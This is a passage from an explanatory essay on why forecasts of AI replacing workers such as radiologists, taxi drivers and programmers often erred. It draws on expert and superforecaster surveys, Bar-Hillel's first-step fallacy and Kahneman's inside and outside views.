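The labour economist David Autor told Lohr that predictions of lost jobs often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". That criticism applies to Hinton's advice about training, and probably to Altman's forecast about office jobs. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the CheXNet study of pneumonia, now judges AI by the range of tasks it can do. He told RSNA that the turning point will come when a system can handle the same range as a senior trainee.

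Forecasts about driverless cars failed for a different reason. Driving is most of a taxi driver's job, and the cars couldn't yet do it. Amodei's forecast about code is also a different case, because he distinguished writing code from deciding what it should do.

AI researchers distinguish tasks from jobs when a question prompts them to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

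That gap of 69 years makes little sense, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but they suggest that some may have thought about adoption anyway when they read the word "occupation". The question about occupations also came after questions about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents more cautious. If either explanation is right, researchers know about the obstacles to replacing workers but overlook them when thinking about what a machine can do.

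AI researchers also see more difficulty in their own work than in other people's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers when AI could take over particular jobs. The median answers were 31 to 46 years for surgeons and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers, depending on where respondents had studied. In 2023, 91 researchers named an occupation in computing or mathematics as among the last that would be automated, and 56 named one in healthcare. AI research may be harder to automate than surgery, but within three years of the 2023 survey, AI was writing most of the new code at the companies that build it.

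### The first success

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, noticed that people who had got a computer to perform a task badly tended to think they were most of the way to having it perform well. He argued that the step from poor performance to good is usually much longer than the step from nothing to poor performance. Critics of AI call this mistake the first-step fallacy.

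Google's driverless car team, for example, completed its ten difficult routes in under two years, then needed about ten more years to open a service to the public. Musk's account of software that improves and then levels off shows how the mistake arises. Suppose a new version has 100 faults and engineers fix 30 in the first month. At that rate they would finish in just over three months. But if they fix only half as many each month as in the month before, they will never fix more than 60 without a new approach.

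Early successes in radiology came where researchers had plenty of labelled images. Gans points out that most findings have far fewer reliably labelled images than a model needs. Success with a common disease was therefore a poor guide to how long the other findings would take.

Early success does sometimes predict further progress. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI went from writing almost no pull requests to writing about 90 percent of them in less than a year. Bar-Hillel himself made the opposite mistake. In 1960 he argued that a computer couldn't translate "The box was in the pen" correctly without knowing the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens, and he dismissed the idea of giving a machine that much general knowledge. Language models now translate such sentences routinely. An early success is a good guide if the same method will solve the remaining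 problems, but a demonstration rarely shows whether it will.

### The inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project tend to underestimate how long it will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman's favourite example came from the 1970s, when he belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. Everyone on the team estimated that it would take about two more years, but it took eight. After hearing the estimates, Kahneman asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, although minutes earlier he had given much the same estimate as everyone else.

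Kahneman said people take the inside view when they reason from the details of their own project, and the outside view when they reason from the record of similar projects. The carmakers seem to have taken the inside view when they set production dates, as does Musk, who hardly lengthened his forecasts after each miss. But the inside view worked well for Amodei when he made forecasts about Anthropic's own teams, because he could watch their code change from month to month and few of the remaining obstacles lay outside the company. Although General Motors and Ford controlled their factories, they could not control what their cars would meet on the road.

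A current forecast allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027. The share was 0.27 percent at the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast was 7.3 percent, which would require the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland works with the institute and is a superforecaster, meaning he has been among the most accurate people in past forecasting tournaments. He forecast 2.2 percent.

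In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says he looked at how quickly other technologies had spread and assumed that the share would double every year. He suspected that the other experts had paid too little attention to manufacturing and to regulation, which companies must deal with city by city. Waymo's rides have since grown at nearly his rate, from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to roughly 630,000 in September 2026. If the whole market keeps to that pace, the experts' median forecast will be more than three times too high. Mayland thought he might be proved wrong if Musk converted a large number of existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once.

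### Rare errors and other people's fields

Some insiders may have assumed that a system with a low average error rate would soon make few dangerous errors too. Urmson probably didn't, because he had already worked out how rare a driverless car's serious errors would have to be. But he couldn't tell from that calculation how long it would take to make them that rare.

The RadLE 2.0 radiology study accuses executives and investors of overstating what AI can do in medicine. According to The Decoder, it found that claims of AI diagnosing better than 99 percent of doctors rest mostly on anecdotes and simulations.

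Gans complains more broadly that scientists go beyond what they know and call for action on matters they don't fully understand. The Mayo Clinic's radiologists, who did understand the job, forecast better than Hinton. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs the department, told Lohr that in 2016 they hadn't expected AI to replace them because "We knew how hard it is". By 2025 the clinic had 55 percent more radiologists, for a total of more than 400. The increase is far above national growth, so much of it must be due to the clinic's own expansion.

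But a lack of outside expertise can't be the whole explanation. Hinton's date was also wrong for image analysis, his own field, and some doctors predicted in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists. The institute's panel is a better test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, and found only small differences, few of them statistically significant. If computer scientists expected fast change mainly because they knew little economics, the economists should have expected much slower change.

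The larger gap is between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel rejects as too early. They may know things that outsiders don't, but they are also the most likely to take the inside view.

### What people could have known in 2016

A forecaster in October 2016 could have found good evidence that replacing radiologists would be slow. Dhanoa and colleagues had reported in 2013 that hospital radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. The large study in which mammography software led to more biopsies without finding more cancers dated from 2007. In April 2016, RAND had published its calculation of the test miles needed for driverless cars.

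Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb did this kind of research for their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They expected that people would still be needed to choose which image to take, use live images during procedures, interpret the machine's output, override the machine and train machines on new technologies. But they didn't predict that radiologists would do this work. They thought other specialists might take it over, or hospitals might create a new job combining radiology with pathology, the study of tissue samples. Their research gave good reasons to think that hospitals would still need people, but not to think that they would need more radiologists.

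It was much harder to foresee whether hospitals would keep ordering so many more scans, or when a single model would cover most abdominal conditions. If the growth in scans had stopped, even modest software might have reduced the number of radiologists.

Other AI researchers were generally less bold than Hinton. Grace and colleagues ran their first survey in May and June 2016, a few months before he spoke, and 352 researchers replied, or 21 percent of those invited. Their combined forecasts put a 50 percent chance on AI outperforming truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Grace and colleagues didn't ask about radiologists, and surgery also requires manual skill, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Hinton's forecast, the best known of 2016, didn't reflect what the field thought.

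### How groups of experts have scored

Surveyed researchers have usually expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, while the best-known insiders have usually expected them too early. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by about the end of 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many considered a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the best model scored about 50 percent.

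Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on the scoring rules. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Mayland found that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Under those rules, a solution that appeared in 2026 would not count by 2027. He therefore put the chance at 2 percent by 2027 but 40 percent by 2030. The median expert gave 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

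The wording of the question can also move the forecast date by more than a decade. When AI Impacts asked people in 2023 for the chance that machines would do every task within a given number of years, the answers implied an even chance in 34 years. When it asked others for the year the chance would reach 50 percent, they gave a date 17 years away. A date from a single expert on a stage could be just as sensitive to the wording.

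Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament that it held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Thirty-eight of the 172 questions now have answers. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
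| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

A 25 percent chance is not small, so any one of the experts' first three misses would be unremarkable. But progress was faster than they had forecast in all four cases.

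In the same tournament, superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic on questions about building and running physical plants. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI test scores but less accurate for carbon capture.

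Forecasts about driverless cars have also tended to put physical deployment too early. In *Where to next?*, McKinsey's third survey of the industry's leaders, respondents again pushed back the dates by which they expected widespread use, even as commercial rides were growing quickly.

The pattern doesn't hold for software that companies can sell online. In late 2024, 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

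| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were fairly accurate about benchmarks, but their revenue forecasts were far too low. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. If they had applied the same growth rate to the true figure of about $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which is still much too low. Revenue is evidence that customers are paying for AI, but not that they have replaced staff with it.

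Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third among the 421, made similar errors. She wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of the mistake people usually warn about. She then became too cautious about capability. In the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could do that year already looked too low. Forecasters can easily overcorrect for the previous year's error. That summer, after news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, she also gave up her prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, though she later found the case less clear. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had been far more cautious, giving AI an even chance of proving theorems fit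 for such journals by about 2045.

The expert panel's forecasts about work can't be checked yet. Its 339 members, whom the institute surveys about once a month, include highly cited scientists, economists and staff of leading AI companies. The median member expects people to use generative AI in 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. The median member also expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the panel forecasts a fall of 4 percent or more. The median member therefore expects much wider use of AI and slower growth in white-collar jobs, but not the mass unemployment that Amodei described.

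Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of the panel's experts who thought AI would most likely matter as much as electricity or the car rose from 38 percent in the first survey to 53 percent in the spring of 2026.

### In defence of the early forecasts

Hinton says he was right about the direction, which can matter more than the date to someone choosing a career. A student who began training in 2016 started work in about 2023 and may retire in about 2055. If AI takes over most reading of scans in 2035, Hinton's five-year forecast will be 14 years late, but the change will still affect 20 of that student's 32 working years. This defence is weak, though, because a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong.

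A warning can also be useful before anyone knows when the change will come. The Mayo Clinic ignored Hinton's advice about training, but Lohr reports that his forecast, together with progress in image recognition, prompted the leaders of its radiology department to set up a group in 2016 to study AI. The department now has an AI team of 40 people. One of its tools measures the volume of a kidney instantly, which saves the radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time.

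The value of an early warning depends on what people do about it. If a hospital can spend $2 million preparing for a change that would otherwise cost it $20 million, the preparation is worthwhile when the change has more than a 10 percent chance of happening. Closing training programmes requires far more certainty, because if the hospital is wrong, it must wait six or seven years for new radiologists.

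AI systems are also more general than they were in 2016, so the old failures are weaker evidence against new forecasts. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. They looked especially vulnerable to AI but have done well, so he worries less about other jobs. But radiologists benefited from payment rules and licensing that don't protect most office workers, and for most of the decade AI could look for only one condition at a time.
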